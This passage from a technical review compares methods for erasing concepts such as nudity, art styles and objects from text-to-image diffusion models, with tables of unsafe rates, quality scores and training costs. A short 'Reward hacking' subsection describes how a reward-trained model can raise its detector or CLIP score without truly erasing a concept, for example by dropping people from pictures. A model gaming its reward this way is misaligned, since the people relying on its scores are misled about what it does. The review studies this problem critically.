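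A direct test would keep the loss, prompts, LoRA and computing time the same and change only the source of the states. It could compare noised pictures of the safe concept, stored rollouts of the original model and fresh rollouts of the student. Zheng and colleagues report no such experiment. The closest evidence comes from *DiffusionOPD*, where a student trained on its teachers' pictures improved more slowly, and levelled off lower, than one trained on its own rollouts. However, the two students also had different losses.

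The training prompts may also explain OPSD-Erase's results. ESD trains on a single short erase prompt, while OPSD-Erase uses 2,000, so variety in wording may account for some of the difference between them. The paper's wording test also complicates the account, because Concept Ablation removed cats almost as completely as OPSD-Erase despite making larger errors in the probe.

### Results on sexual content

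The table gives unsafe rates for sexual content on both models. AdvUnlearn edits Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The ESD-style row is Zheng and colleagues' adaptation of ESD to Z-Image. DVE (Differential Vector Erasure) steers the model during sampling without changing its weights.

| Model | I2P | MMA | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 34.69% | 79.00% | 83.44% | 59.49% | 57.75% |
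| AdvUnlearn | 1.71% | 0.30% | 1.99% | 6.33% | 3.52% |
| TRCE | 1.29% | 1.40% | 1.99% | 1.27% | 0.70% |
| OPSD-Erase | 0.54% | 0.60% | 1.99% | 0% | 0% |
| Z-Image, unedited | 10.63% | 42.30% | 46.36% | 41.77% | 17.61% |
| ESD-style | 1.83% | 0.50% | 3.97% | 19.00% | 3.52% |
| DVE | 1.50% | 0.90% | 7.28% | 7.59% | 2.11% |
| OPSD-Erase | 1.07% | 0% | 0% | 1.27% | 2.81% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, OPSD-Erase matches or slightly beats TRCE on every set. The rates correspond to about 14 flagged images for OPSD-Erase and 31 for TRCE, out of roughly 2,300. On Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, the difference is one image each. The setups also differ, since the TRCE figures match those published by Chen and colleagues, who sampled in 30 steps rather than 50. NudeNet makes enough mistakes that a difference of 17 images is only moderate evidence of better erasure, but the reduction from the unedited model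 is far too large for such mistakes to explain.

The erasure did little measurable harm to ordinary pictures. FID went from 27.18 to 27.23 and the CLIP score from 30.97 to 30.79. TRCE scored 26.89 and 30.71, so the two methods are practically equal here. AdvUnlearn, which also erases strongly, had a worse FID (29.65) and a clearly lower CLIP score (28.93).

Z-Image produces less nudity even before editing, and OPSD-Erase had the lowest rate on four of the five prompt sets. DVE did better by one image on the fifth, UnlearnDiffAtk. OPSD-Erase also preserved more of the model's ability to follow detailed instructions, with a GenEval score of 59.05, compared with 61.21 before editing and about 54 for both other methods. But OPSD-Erase had the lowest CLIP score of the three, at 27.53, down from 28.51 before editing. Two other scores, which estimate how much people would like a picture, also fell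 somewhat.

### Seven kinds of harmful content

OPSD-Erase is less impressive when one model must unlearn all seven I2P categories. Zheng and colleagues tested this with the Q16 detector. The table adds TRCE's results from Chen and colleagues, who used the same detector and report the same rates for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Category | SD 1.4, unedited | TRCE | OPSD-Erase on SD 1.4 | Z-Image, unedited | OPSD-Erase on Z-Image |
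|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Harassment | 19.7% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 11.2% | 5.3% |
| Violence | 40.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| Self-harm | 35.5% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Sexual | 54.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Shocking | 42.1% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 20.4% | 5.0% |
| Illegal activity | 19.4% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 9.8% | 4.4% |
| Overall | 35.6% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% |

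Zheng and colleagues describe OPSD-Erase's 4.0% as the lowest overall rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They leave TRCE out of their table for this test, although they include it in the one for sexual content. TRCE has half the overall rate and does better in every category except sexual content. The CLIP scores are close, at 30.48 for TRCE and 30.82 for OPSD-Erase. On this wider set of concepts, training along the student's whole trajectory has not been shown to work better than TRCE's mostly textual edit plus early correction.

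The replacement is probably harder to specify for these categories. A clothed person is an obvious alternative to a nude one, but hate or illegal activity covers many unrelated scenes, and a short template with one subject captures few of them. On Z-Image, the rates for harassment and illegal activity fell by only about half. The wider erasure also reduced quality more than erasing sexual content alone. FID on Stable Diffusion rose to 28.73, and GenEval on Z-Image fell to 55.23. Images from the ESD-style model were flagged even less often on Z-Image, at 1.3% overall, but only because the model had largely stopped following prompts.

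### Ten objects, together and one after another

To test many erasures at once, Zheng and colleagues chose ordinary objects, which are common in training data and so should be harder to remove than rare unsafe content. They gave each object a fixed replacement, turning bananas into apples, motorcycles into bicycles, snowmen into stone carvings and umbrellas into swords. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then checks whether the old object still appears.

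Unedited Z-Image drew the requested object in 76% to 100% of images, depending on the object. After OPSD-Erase removed all ten objects together, the checker found none of them, while the ESD-style model still drew them in about 20% of images on average. GenEval fell only slightly, from 61.21 to 60.07. With 100 test prompts per object, the true failure rate for any one object could still be as high as about 3%, but the result across all ten is strong.

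In the sequential test, Zheng and colleagues erased one more object in each of ten training rounds. After the last round, all ten objects were still erased and the GenEval score was 61.58. By contrast, Lee and colleagues saw a collapse when they used Concept Ablation to remove twelve artistic styles in sequence. George and colleagues also warn that fixed replacements can cause severe damage when a developer erases one concept after another. The retention prompts on student rollouts may prevent such damage here, since every round pulls unrelated pictures back towards the teacher. But objects may also be easier to erase than styles, and Zheng and colleagues did not test another method on the same sequence.

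GenEval was lower after the first round (57.48) than after the tenth. Ten rounds are unlikely to do less damage than one, so differences of about four points may be ordinary variation between training runs. If so, the drop from 61.21 to 59.05 after the removal of sexual content could also be ordinary variation. None of these scores measures the effect on closely related concepts, such as tigers after the removal of cats.

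### Limits of the method

Zheng and colleagues tested only text prompts. The erasure might fail if a user starts from an existing picture, uses an editing tool or attaches a control module that sets the pose. Their threat model also excludes later fine-tuning. They took their adversarial prompts from existing collections and left attacks that adapt to the edited model for future work. They do not rule out that a sufficiently suggestive prompt could bring the concept back.

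Training also takes more compute than simpler off-policy methods, because the student has to generate new rollouts throughout. Ten-step rollouts and LoRA reduce the compute needed, and correcting fewer states may reduce it further. Chow and colleagues compared sparse methods, which query the teacher at a few states per rollout, with a dense method, which queries it throughout, on general image generation and editing. With equal numbers of training examples, the dense method led in three of four settings. With equal training time, a sparse method led in three of four because it processed more examples. If erasure behaves the same way, correcting every state may not be the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

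The most basic limitation of OPSD-Erase, which Concept Ablation shares, is that someone has to choose what replaces the erased concept. Zheng and colleagues add that the result depends on the choice of retention prompts. George and colleagues make a similar criticism of fixed replacements in general and propose a target that doesn't need one. Their ideal model makes pictures of the concept less likely under each prompt and leaves the relative probabilities of all other pictures unchanged. If a prompt originally produced a nude half the time, a person in a coat 30% of the time and a person in a suit 20% of the time, complete erasure would give 60% coats and 40% suits. With this target, nobody has to name a safe alternative, but it requires a reliable score for how strongly a picture shows the concept. OPSD-Erase needs only the pairs of prompts during training, not such a score.

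## Reward-trained teachers distilled into one model in FlowErase

The teacher in OPSD-Erase is the original model with a safer prompt. Another way to make a teacher is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several images, an automatic scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. *FlowErase-RL*, from May 2026, uses this method to train models that each forget one concept. *FlowErase-OPD*, released in August 2026 by largely the same group, combines twelve of these models into one.

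The main experiments in both papers use FLUX.1 Schnell, a flow-matching model designed to generate images in a few steps. Sampling takes 12 steps and uses no guidance.

### Scoring finished pictures

To erase nudity, FlowErase-RL starts from pairs of prompts written by GPT-4. One prompt asks for nudity, and its partner is as similar as possible without it. The model draws a group of pictures for the first prompt. A detector then gives each picture $x_0$ a score $n$ for how harmless it looks and a score $e$ for how explicit it looks, while CLIP measures how well the picture matches the safe prompt. The reward is

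$$r = n - 2e + \text{CLIP}(x_0, c_{\text{safe}})$$

What matters for training is how a picture compares with the rest of its group. With $\bar r$ as the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ as its standard deviation, the group-relative advantage of picture $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here is an example with four pictures for "a nude woman in a garden". The scores are invented, and the mean reward is 0.24.

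| Picture | $n$ | $e$ | CLIP | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed woman in a garden | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Nude woman in a garden | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.28 | −1.22 | −1.49 |
| Half-dressed woman in a garden | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 | −0.09 | −0.34 |
| Empty garden | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.17 | 0.95 |

Leaving out some safeguards, the trainer moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

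$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p_S\big(x^{(i)}_{t-1}\mid x^{(i)}_t, c\big)$$

This makes the steps that led to the clothed woman and the empty garden more likely under the erase prompt, and the other steps less likely. The safeguards limit the size of each update and penalise distance from the original model. As in EraseFlow, the sampler has to add random noise so that each step has a probability that training can change. If every picture in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

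For objects and painters' styles, the reward is the CLIP term alone. An image generated from the prompt "a church near a tree" gets a high reward if it matches the same prompt without the church.

To protect other abilities, FlowErase-RL sends some batches to a second reward. The model draws a picture for a retention prompt $c_{\text{keep}}$, and the trainer compares it with a stored reference picture $x_{\text{ref}}$:

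$$r_{\text{keep}} = \text{CLIP}(x_0, c_{\text{keep}}) - 0.5\,\big[1-\cos(x_0, x_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The cosine measures how similar the two pictures' CLIP embeddings are. The share of retention batches rises when a running average of the erasure reward reaches 0.7 and falls when the average drops below 0.4.

The paper tests this arrangement only once, on a single object, the gas pump. Without the retention reward, erasure failed almost completely. A classifier still found the pump 88.8% as often as before training, compared with 0% with both rewards. It isn't obvious why a retention reward should make erasure work.

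### One score or a correction at every step

A reward is one number for a whole image, so all 12 steps of a rollout share the same advantage. If an early step adds a nude figure to a garden scene, the later steps that add roses get the same penalty. These errors average out over many rollouts, but this takes a lot of sampling.

A teacher's prediction gives the student much more information than a reward does. At each state, the teacher predicts a full velocity of thousands of numbers, so the student learns the direction and size of its error. The earlier toy latent has clothed figures at −1 and nudes at +1. If the student moves from 0.3 to 0.6 and the teacher would move to −0.1, the correction is −0.7. With a reward, the model learns only that the rollout ending at +1 scored worse than others in its group. It has to sample the better move by chance before training can reinforce it.

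Treating agreement with a teacher as a reward wastes information. Li and colleagues prove in *DiffusionOPD* that it gives the same average gradient as training directly on the squared difference between student and teacher, but with extra random noise. In their experiments, the direct method also learned faster and reached higher scores.

A large advantage of rewards is that they don't require a model that already behaves correctly. FlowErase therefore trains the teachers with rewards, then combines them into one model using step-by-step corrections.

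Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, try to get more out of a reward by adding a second network, called a critic. The critic looks at a partly denoised picture and predicts the final reward $V$. Each step then has its own advantage:

$$A_t = r - V(x_t, c, t)$$

Credit goes mostly to steps taken while the outcome is still uncertain. For example, if a rollout ends with a reward of 0.9 and the critic predicted 0.4 at an early step, that step gets an advantage of 0.5. If the critic predicted 0.88 near the end, when the figure was already clothed, the late step gets only 0.02.

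Early states are hard for the critic to judge because they show little of the image. In a test with 20 kinds of object, it identified the right one from noisy states 43% of the time, compared with 30% for a version that wasn't given the noise level. Even a perfect critic could only rate the moves the model tried, not suggest a better one.

### Reward hacking

In the example above, the empty garden received a slightly higher reward than the clothed woman, although the prompt asked for a woman. CLIP scores vary much less than the detector's scores, so the reward depends mostly on the detector. A model trained on this reward could learn to avoid drawing people.

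This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score should measure. A worse case would be a picture that a person sees as nude but the detector rates as harmless. Vysotskyi and colleagues name this as a risk of their method.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in ordinary image generation. A reward for human preference led to oversaturated colours, while a reward based on an object detector led to simple scenes built around the requested object. Every reward tested also led to physically implausible images, such as ones with duplicated limbs or a human body merging into a bear's head. Combining two rewards helped only partly.

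They then gave eight existing reward models 202 pairs of pictures, one sound and one defective in each pair. The best model scored 68%, where guessing would give 50%. A CLIP term may therefore do little to stop an eraser from producing defective pictures that roughly match the prompt.

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) provides direct evidence from erasure too. It trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a detector's score as the only reward. Between epochs 10 and 50, the share of pictures without detected nudity rose from 90.8% to 96.1%, while the CLIP score on everyday prompts fell from 31.05 to 29.84. When the only reward was for matching the text, the CLIP score held at about 31, but the share without detected nudity levelled off near 94%.

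The FlowErase papers train with one nudity detector and test with another, NudeNet. This gives some protection against misleading results, because NudeNet may catch pictures that the first detector misses. However, the papers use CLIP in both training and testing. FlowErase-RL's CLIP score for ordinary pictures rose from 31.33 to 32.57, above the unedited model's score, and the paper presents this as an improvement in generation. Since the reward includes the same kind of score, the rise is weak evidence that the pictures got better. The paper acknowledges that its pictures became less varied.

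### Why train the teachers separately

FlowErase-RL can also erase several objects in one training run, but the damage grows quickly as more are added. The table gives the share of original recognitions that remain for the erased objects and for the other tested objects.

| Objects erased together | Erased objects | Other objects | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 97.5% | 38.85 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 91.5% | 45.63 |
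| 5 | 4.3% | 71.3% | 50.50 |
| 10 | 5.5% | – | 75.07 |

Li and colleagues give two likely reasons. Different rewards can pull the weights in conflicting directions, and easy tasks can dominate training while the model makes little progress on hard ones. Training on the tasks one after another avoids the direct conflict, but the model may lose what it learned on earlier tasks. They instead train one teacher per task and then distill the teachers into a single student.

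Their student placed the right objects, wrote legible text and made attractive pictures about as well as the specialist in each task. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) reports a more mixed result with four reward-trained teachers. Its combined student was the best at legible text, but several specialists still beat it on their own criteria.

How much time this saves depends on how many machines are available. Li and colleagues count 86 hours for the slowest teacher and 11 for the student, against about 130 for training on all the rewards jointly. That assumes the three teachers train at the same time. Training them one after another would bring the total to 177 hours, including the student. FlowErase-OPD has twelve teachers, so training them all at once would take more machines.

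### Twelve erasure teachers and a retention teacher

The twelve concepts are nudity, Van Gogh's style and ten objects, including churches, parachutes and tench (a fish). FlowErase-RL supplies a separate teacher for each. A thirteenth teacher, the unedited model, handles retention prompts. The student is a LoRA on the original model, so running it with the LoRA switched off gives the retention teacher, and no second copy of the model has to be stored.

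For each prompt, the student makes a complete rollout and one teacher corrects it at every state. If $T_k$ is the teacher for concept $k$ and $c_k$ is one of its prompts, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb E_k\,\mathbb E_{\text{student rollouts under }c_k}\left[w_k\sum_t \tfrac12\big\|\mu_S(x_t,c_k)-\mu_{T_k}(x_t,c_k)\big\|^2\right]$$

The squared difference is the same as in OPSD-Erase, with an added weight $w_k$. Teacher and student receive the same prompt, because the teacher's erasure is built into its parameters. The teacher's corrections to half-drawn nudes may be more reliable than those in OPSD-Erase, because its reward training used prompts for nudity from the start.

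The student also copies its teachers' faults. If a teacher has learned to fool the detector, the student will learn to do the same, even though its training doesn't use the detector's score. A weak teacher also limits the student. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD models as teachers, NudeNet found 357 exposed body parts for the ESD nudity teacher and 356 for the student, compared with 621 for the unedited model.

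Some of the retention prompts are captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with the names of erased concepts removed. The retention prompts' share of training rises to 25% over the first ten epochs, so that the student begins to learn the erasures before being pulled back toward the original model.

### Shifting effort to the concepts that resist most

Nudity is the difficult case because people are common in COCO. The nudity teacher changes how the student draws bodies, while the retention teacher is meant to keep ordinary bodies unchanged. FlowErase-OPD therefore adjusts the emphasis on each concept after every epoch, based on a running average $\bar\ell_k$ of the student's loss on that concept. Each update gives 90% of the weight to the previous average and 10% to the latest epoch's loss.

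The running average affects both how often a concept comes up and how strongly each example counts. The concept's share of the erasure batches is

$$s_k = \frac{\bar\ell_k^{\,\kappa}}{\sum_j \bar\ell_j^{\,\kappa}}$$

and its weight in the loss, which the trainer keeps between fixed limits, is

$$w_k = \left(\frac{\bar\ell_k}{\bar\ell}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the mean over all concepts. The exponents $\kappa$ and $\eta$ control how strongly the method favours difficult concepts.

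Suppose the running losses are 0.006 for nudity, 0.002 for churches and 0.001 for Van Gogh, and both exponents are 1. Nudity then gets 67% of the erasure batches, churches 22% and Van Gogh 11%. The mean loss is 0.003, so the weights are 2, 0.67 and 0.33. Nudity appears six times as often as Van Gogh and has six times the weight each time, so its total weight is 36 times as large.

The share of retention batches also depends on the concept with the largest running loss. The share drops by three percentage points if that loss is 0.004 or more and rises by three if it is 0.001 or less, but it stays between 15% and 30%. In the example, the nudity loss of 0.006 would cut the share from 25% to 22%.

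FlowErase-OPD describes this system as removing the need to tune each concept by hand, but in its settings nudity starts with four times the sampling weight and three times the loss weight of the other concepts. The loss is also an indirect measure of difficulty, since it measures how far the student is from the teacher, not how much nudity the student generates. A student could generate clothed people differently from its teacher and still have a high loss.

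The ablation suggests that the adjustments mostly repair damage from the retention teacher. "Remaining" is again the share of the original detections.

| Version | Nudity remaining | Objects remaining | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure teachers only | 11.29% | 4.60% | 45.33 | 30.68 |
| With the retention teacher | 32.56% | 5.27% | 41.36 | 32.02 |
| With adaptive effort as well | 10.96% | 0.62% | 42.05 | 31.25 |

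Without the retention teacher or any adjustments, the student removes nearly as much nudity as the full method. Most of the improvement in nudity removal over joint reward training, which leaves 27.91%, therefore comes from combining separately trained teachers. The adjustments help more with removing objects and keeping ordinary pictures intact.

### Results on nudity

The I2P figures for the main measure in the FlowErase papers, the attack success rate, match a count of exposed body parts, although the papers describe the measure as a comparison of flagged images before and after erasure. NudeNet found 602 exposed parts before erasure and 66 after, a ratio of 10.96%. Those 66 parts can appear in at most 1.4% of the 4,703 images. The percentages below are therefore much larger than the share of unsafe images would be on I2P, and they are not comparable with the rates for OPSD-Erase.

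| Model | Body parts on I2P | Average remaining, seven prompt sets | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited FLUX.1 Schnell | 602 | 100% | 21.98 | 31.33 |
| ESD, all concepts | 482 | 77.94% | 13.65 | 31.50 |
| ESD, nudity only | 419 | 50.80% | 21.60 | 31.06 |
| DVE | 201 | 27.97% | 23.89 | 30.16 |
| FlowErase-RL, all concepts | 168 | 23.80% | 64.74 | 30.43 |
| FlowErase-RL, nudity only | 53 | 8.73% | 21.27 | 32.57 |
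| FlowErase-OPD | 66 | 6.08% | 21.11 | 32.19 |

FlowErase-OPD has the lowest average across the seven prompt sets. Three of the sets are versions of Ring-A-Bell, so that attack has a lot of influence on the averages. Counting the three as one changes the averages to 5.3% for FlowErase-OPD, 7.5% for its nudity teacher and 29.0% for joint reward training, but the order stays the same.

FlowErase-OPD leaves far fewer detections than joint reward training on six of the seven sets. The gap is widest on MMA, where 0.88% of the detections remain with FlowErase-OPD, compared with 48.68% with joint reward training. However, FlowErase-OPD needs twelve reward-training runs before distillation begins, so extra computing time may account for some of its lead.

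The student also does better than its nudity teacher on all six adversarial sets, but worse on I2P. Some differences are tiny. The percentages on UnlearnDiffAtk fit an original count of 122 detections, which would mean three detections for the student and six for the teacher. No experiment explains how the student surpassed its teacher. Learning to avoid eleven other concepts or training for longer might have helped.

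The count of 16 exposed bellies that *FlowErase-OPD* lists for the teacher is also doubtful. It would bring the teacher's total to 68, which is worse than the student's, but both papers give the total as 53. *FlowErase-RL* lists one belly, which agrees with that total, so the 16 is probably a misprint.

More than half of the original 602 detections were armpits, bellies and feet. Detections of breasts, buttocks and genitals fell from 213 to 34 for the student and 28 for the teacher, but detections of male genitals rose from 4 to 8 for the student and 11 for the teacher. These counts are small and NudeNet makes mistakes, but the reward's detector may be less sensitive to male nudity.

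*FlowErase-OPD* claims the best FID of all the methods, at 21.11, but its own table shows a better FID, 13.65, for ESD trained on all concepts. That ESD model erases poorly, leaving 482 body parts, so the claim would be fair if limited to methods that remove most of the nudity. Even among those methods, the lead over the nudity teacher is only 0.16.

ESD's score is a good reason to be careful with FID here. The unedited model scores 21.98 against real photographs, so an edited model can improve its FID by making its ordinary pictures look more like those photographs, even though erasure should leave ordinary pictures unchanged.

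### Results on all twelve concepts

FlowErase-OPD leaves an average of 0.62% of the original recognitions of the ten objects, compared with 0.77% for the ten separate teachers and 5.5% for joint reward training. Its FID is 42.05, close to the unedited model's 43.55 and far below joint training's 75.07. In a test with 50 prompts for Van Gogh's style, a classifier no longer recognised the style in any of the student's pictures.

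However, the results for nudity and objects seem to come from different students. The paper also reports scores after different lengths of training:

| Training epochs | Nudity remaining | Objects remaining | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.96% | 5.24% | 41.29 |
| 2,000 | 10.63% | 1.18% | 41.65 |
| 4,000 | 12.79% | 0.62% | 42.05 |

The main results combine the nudity score from 1,000 epochs, which corresponds to 66 body parts, with the object score from 4,000 epochs. By 4,000 epochs, the number of body parts has risen to 77. This rise shows that the concepts still compete, but it doesn't undermine the method, because the student at 2,000 epochs is nearly as good on both scores. According to the paper, the retention teacher gains influence late in training and brings some nudity back.

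Erasing twelve concepts worked about as well as erasing three or five. The paper credits an "orthogonal projection mechanism" for keeping the concepts apart, but its description of the method doesn't include one. The paper also doesn't report how well the student draws objects similar to the erased ones, such as other breeds of dog after English springers are erased.

FlowErase lacks two comparisons that would help explain the result. One would train the student on stored images from the same teachers, to measure how much the student's own rollouts contribute. The other would add the twelve teachers' weight changes together, which would take almost no computing time.

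### Reward training on Stable Diffusion

ForceForget uses the same detector and weights (1 and −2) as FlowErase-RL but sets the target for the rest of the picture differently. The training prompts are just "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic", so they describe no scene to preserve. Han and Li therefore use a model to caption each picture, delete the sexual words from the caption and reward the picture for matching what is left. For example, "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". A further term rewards pictures that look like a clothed person.

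Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning uses a simpler reward, one minus the probability that a detector assigns to explicit content. It has no retention reward, and Vysotskyi and colleagues rely on the weight changes being small to protect the model's other abilities.

The table compares the two with FlowErase-RL's own test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning edits version 1.5, but its starting values come from version 1.4.

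| Method | Body parts on I2P | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowErase-RL | 743 to 29 | 33.11 to 28.35 | 34.86 to 56.38 |
| ForceForget | 810 to 38 | 31.33 to 30.53 | 19.59 to 26.73 |
| Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning | 743 to 40 | 31.34 to 30.27 | – |

All three remove about 95% of the detections, so reward training can suppress nudity on the older model. They differ more in side effects. FlowErase-RL badly damaged ordinary pictures here, though it left them almost unharmed on FLUX. Its paper suggests that a smaller model is easier to change and to break. ForceForget did less harm, perhaps because of its caption reward, but Han and Li show failures in which ordinary prompts gave degraded or cartoon-like pictures.

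Removing objects with the critic had a similar side effect. Vysotskyi and colleagues erased 20 kinds of object, one per model. The target disappeared from 95.4% of pictures, the best result among the eleven methods they compared, but the models drew the other objects correctly only 81.6% of the time. The best method on that measure reached 96.4%.

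## What the methods share, where they differ and what they cost

Despite their different theories, most of these methods use nearly the same loss. At a partly denoised state, the student makes a prediction under the erase prompt, and training moves that prediction towards a target $y$:

$$L=\mathbb E_{x_t\sim d}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\hat\epsilon_S(x_t,t,c)-y(x_t,t)\big\|^2\Big]+L_{\text{keep}}$$

The developer chooses where the states come from ($d$), how much each step counts ($w_t$), what the target is, and whether to add a term $L_{\text{keep}}$ that protects other abilities. TRCE compares two distances instead of one, and EraseFlow nearly fits this form after Grebe and colleagues simplify it. FlowErase-RL does not fit because a reward gives no target for individual states.

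| Method | Source of the target | Source of the states | Steps trained | Weights changed | Protection for other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Frozen copy, pushed away from the concept | Student, erase prompt | One random step per update | Cross-attention layers, or all the others | None in the loss |
| Concept Ablation | Prediction under the safe target prompt | Noised pictures of the safe concept | Random | Cross-attention layers or the whole image network | Ordinary training on safe pictures |
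| TRCE | Frozen copy under the safe and erase prompts | Stored rollouts of the original model | First half | Cross-attention matrices, then image layers | Frozen copy, empty prompt |
| ANT | Frozen copy, with guidance reversed after the early steps | – | Erasure in the middle and late steps | Those that most affect the loss | Early predictions stay as they were |
| EraseFlow | Steps of a safe rollout | Edited model, safe target prompt | 20 of 50, half of them from the last fifth | LoRA | None in the loss |
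| OPSD-Erase | Frozen copy under the safe target prompt | Student, erase prompt | All | LoRA | Frozen copy, retention prompts |
| FlowErase-OPD | Twelve reward-trained teachers | Student, erase prompt | All | LoRA | Unedited model, retention prompts |
| VisualErase | An edited picture | Noised pictures of the concept | Random | Attention layers, or a tenth of the other weights | Frozen copy, edited pictures |

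Protecting a model's other abilities may matter more than training it on-policy, meaning on its own rollouts. ESD trained on-policy in 2023, yet it is one of the weaker erasers here. TRCE uses stored rollouts of the original model and erases nudity about as well as OPSD-Erase. TRCE, OPSD-Erase, FlowErase-OPD and VisualErase all combine strong erasure with good ordinary pictures. These four take their training states from different sources, but all use a frozen model to supply targets for content that should stay. The papers differ in too many other ways for this pattern to settle the question.

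ESD and OPSD-Erase differ in their targets, the number of states they correct, the variety of prompts, the weights they train and the protection they use, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Concept Ablation and OPSD-Erase at least use the same kind of target. Experiments within a single paper are more informative. For example, when Chen and colleagues removed only TRCE's protective term, FID got worse and erasure improved slightly. Kumari and colleagues changed only which stored pictures they trained on, but that test didn't include the student's own rollouts.

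### An edited picture instead of a teacher

*VisualErase*, from October 2026, uses pairs of pictures rather than a teacher for the erasure itself. Each pair has a picture that shows the concept and a copy edited to remove it. For nudity, an inpainting model adds clothes to 109 explicit pictures and leaves everything outside the edited area unchanged.

Let $z$ be the latent of the explicit picture and $z_{\text{edit}}$ the latent of the edited one. Training adds noise to the explicit picture, giving $x_t=\alpha_t z+\sigma_t\epsilon$. The target is the noise prediction that would make the model's estimate of the finished picture equal the edited one:

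$$y=\frac{x_t-\alpha_t z_{\text{edit}}}{\sigma_t}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(z-z_{\text{edit}})$$

Suppose the nude is at +1, the clothed version is at −1, the true noise is 0.5, and the mixing weights are 0.6 for the image and 0.8 for the noise. The state is then 1.0 and the target noise is 2.0. Subtracting the target noise gives $(1.0-0.8\times 2.0)/0.6=-1$, the clothed version. The term added to the true noise is 1.5 here, but it grows as the noise level falls and reaches about 14 near the end of sampling, when the weights are 0.99 and 0.14. An unweighted squared error therefore depends heavily on the late steps.

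The student learns this target with both the prompt and an empty prompt. The frozen copy appears only in the retention term, which keeps the student's predictions on the edited pictures close to the original ones. The paper tested each part on Van Gogh's style. The TINA+ attack searches for a starting noise instead of a prompt.

| Training loss | Style recovered by TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted prediction only | 66% | 16.0 |
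| Unprompted prediction only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, with the retention term | 0% | 14.7 |

The unedited model's FID is 14.0, so the retention term restored most of the lost image quality without weakening the erasure. The choice of which weights to train also matters. With the full loss, training only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers left the style recoverable in 46% of cases and raised FID to 21.1.

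With ordinary prompts for nudity, the share of explicit pictures fell from 35.6% to zero in the paper's own test, and FID rose to 15.5. Some of the edited model's pictures have a censor-style blur where clothes should be, even though the training pictures showed normal clothing.

The method also requires pictures of the unwanted content, so it can't be used for material that is illegal to possess. Commercial editing services may also block the edits needed to prepare the pairs. One blocked a request to replace a celebrity's face, so the group used local models throughout.

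### Training time and memory

Kusumba and colleagues compared training costs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They timed EraseFlow on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Method | Training time (minutes) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.083 | 0.4 |
| EraseFlow | 2.8 | 42.0 |
| MACE | 5 | 11.4 |
| ESD | 45 | 12.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1,440 | 33.7 |

UCE finishes in five seconds because it calculates its edit directly. AdvUnlearn takes a day because it has to keep finding new adversarial prompts as the model changes. Adding AdvUnlearn to EraseFlow brings the total to 1,455 minutes, so the combination that resisted attacks best has none of EraseFlow's speed.

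EraseFlow is fast because it makes only 20 rollouts of 50 steps each, or 1,000 denoising steps in total. ESD makes 1,000 rollouts and stops each at a random point, so it needs about 25,000 steps if a full rollout is 50. EraseFlow's loss combines 20 steps of a trajectory, which is probably why it needs 42 GB of memory, more than consumer graphics cards have.

On-policy training takes more compute because the student has to run many times to produce its training states, and those states go out of date when the weights change. Not counting guidance, Concept Ablation needs two network runs to correct one state, one for the prediction and one for the target. ESD needs about 25 runs to reach a state and three more to correct it. OPSD-Erase corrects ten states using ten runs for the rollout, ten for the student's predictions and ten for the teacher's.

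OPSD-Erase uses three runs per state, only 1.5 times as many as Concept Ablation. This comparison makes OPSD-Erase look somewhat more efficient than it is, because ten states from one rollout belong to the same picture and are probably less useful for training than ten from different pictures. Zheng and colleagues don't report a training time that would show the real difference.

VisualErase uses no rollouts and took 14.2 minutes to erase Van Gogh's style on an H100, a newer data-centre processor. STEREO, which alternates erasure with a search for adversarial prompts, took 30 minutes. Neither figure includes the time needed to prepare the pictures. The nudity version of VisualErase trains for five times as many updates, so it will take considerably longer.

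### Damage to other abilities

Zheng and colleagues' ESD-style model on Z-Image scored much lower on GenEval after wider erasures. Unlearning all seven categories of harmful content left an unsafe rate of 1.3% but reduced the GenEval score from 61.21 to 14.48. Removing ten everyday objects reduced the score to 15.24, while removing only sexual content reduced it to 54.05.

Developers can miss such a collapse if they choose the wrong benchmark, and one who checked only DPG, which uses long, detailed prompts, might have released the model that scored 14.48 on GenEval. That model still scored 81.21 on DPG, compared with 86.31 before editing.

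The ESD-style model is also a competitor's adaptation of ESD. In the FlowErase experiments, ESD trained on twelve concepts hardly harmed FLUX.1 Schnell but left most of the nudity in place. The first adaptation was apparently too strong and the second too weak, so neither is good evidence of what a well-tuned ESD could do on a newer model.

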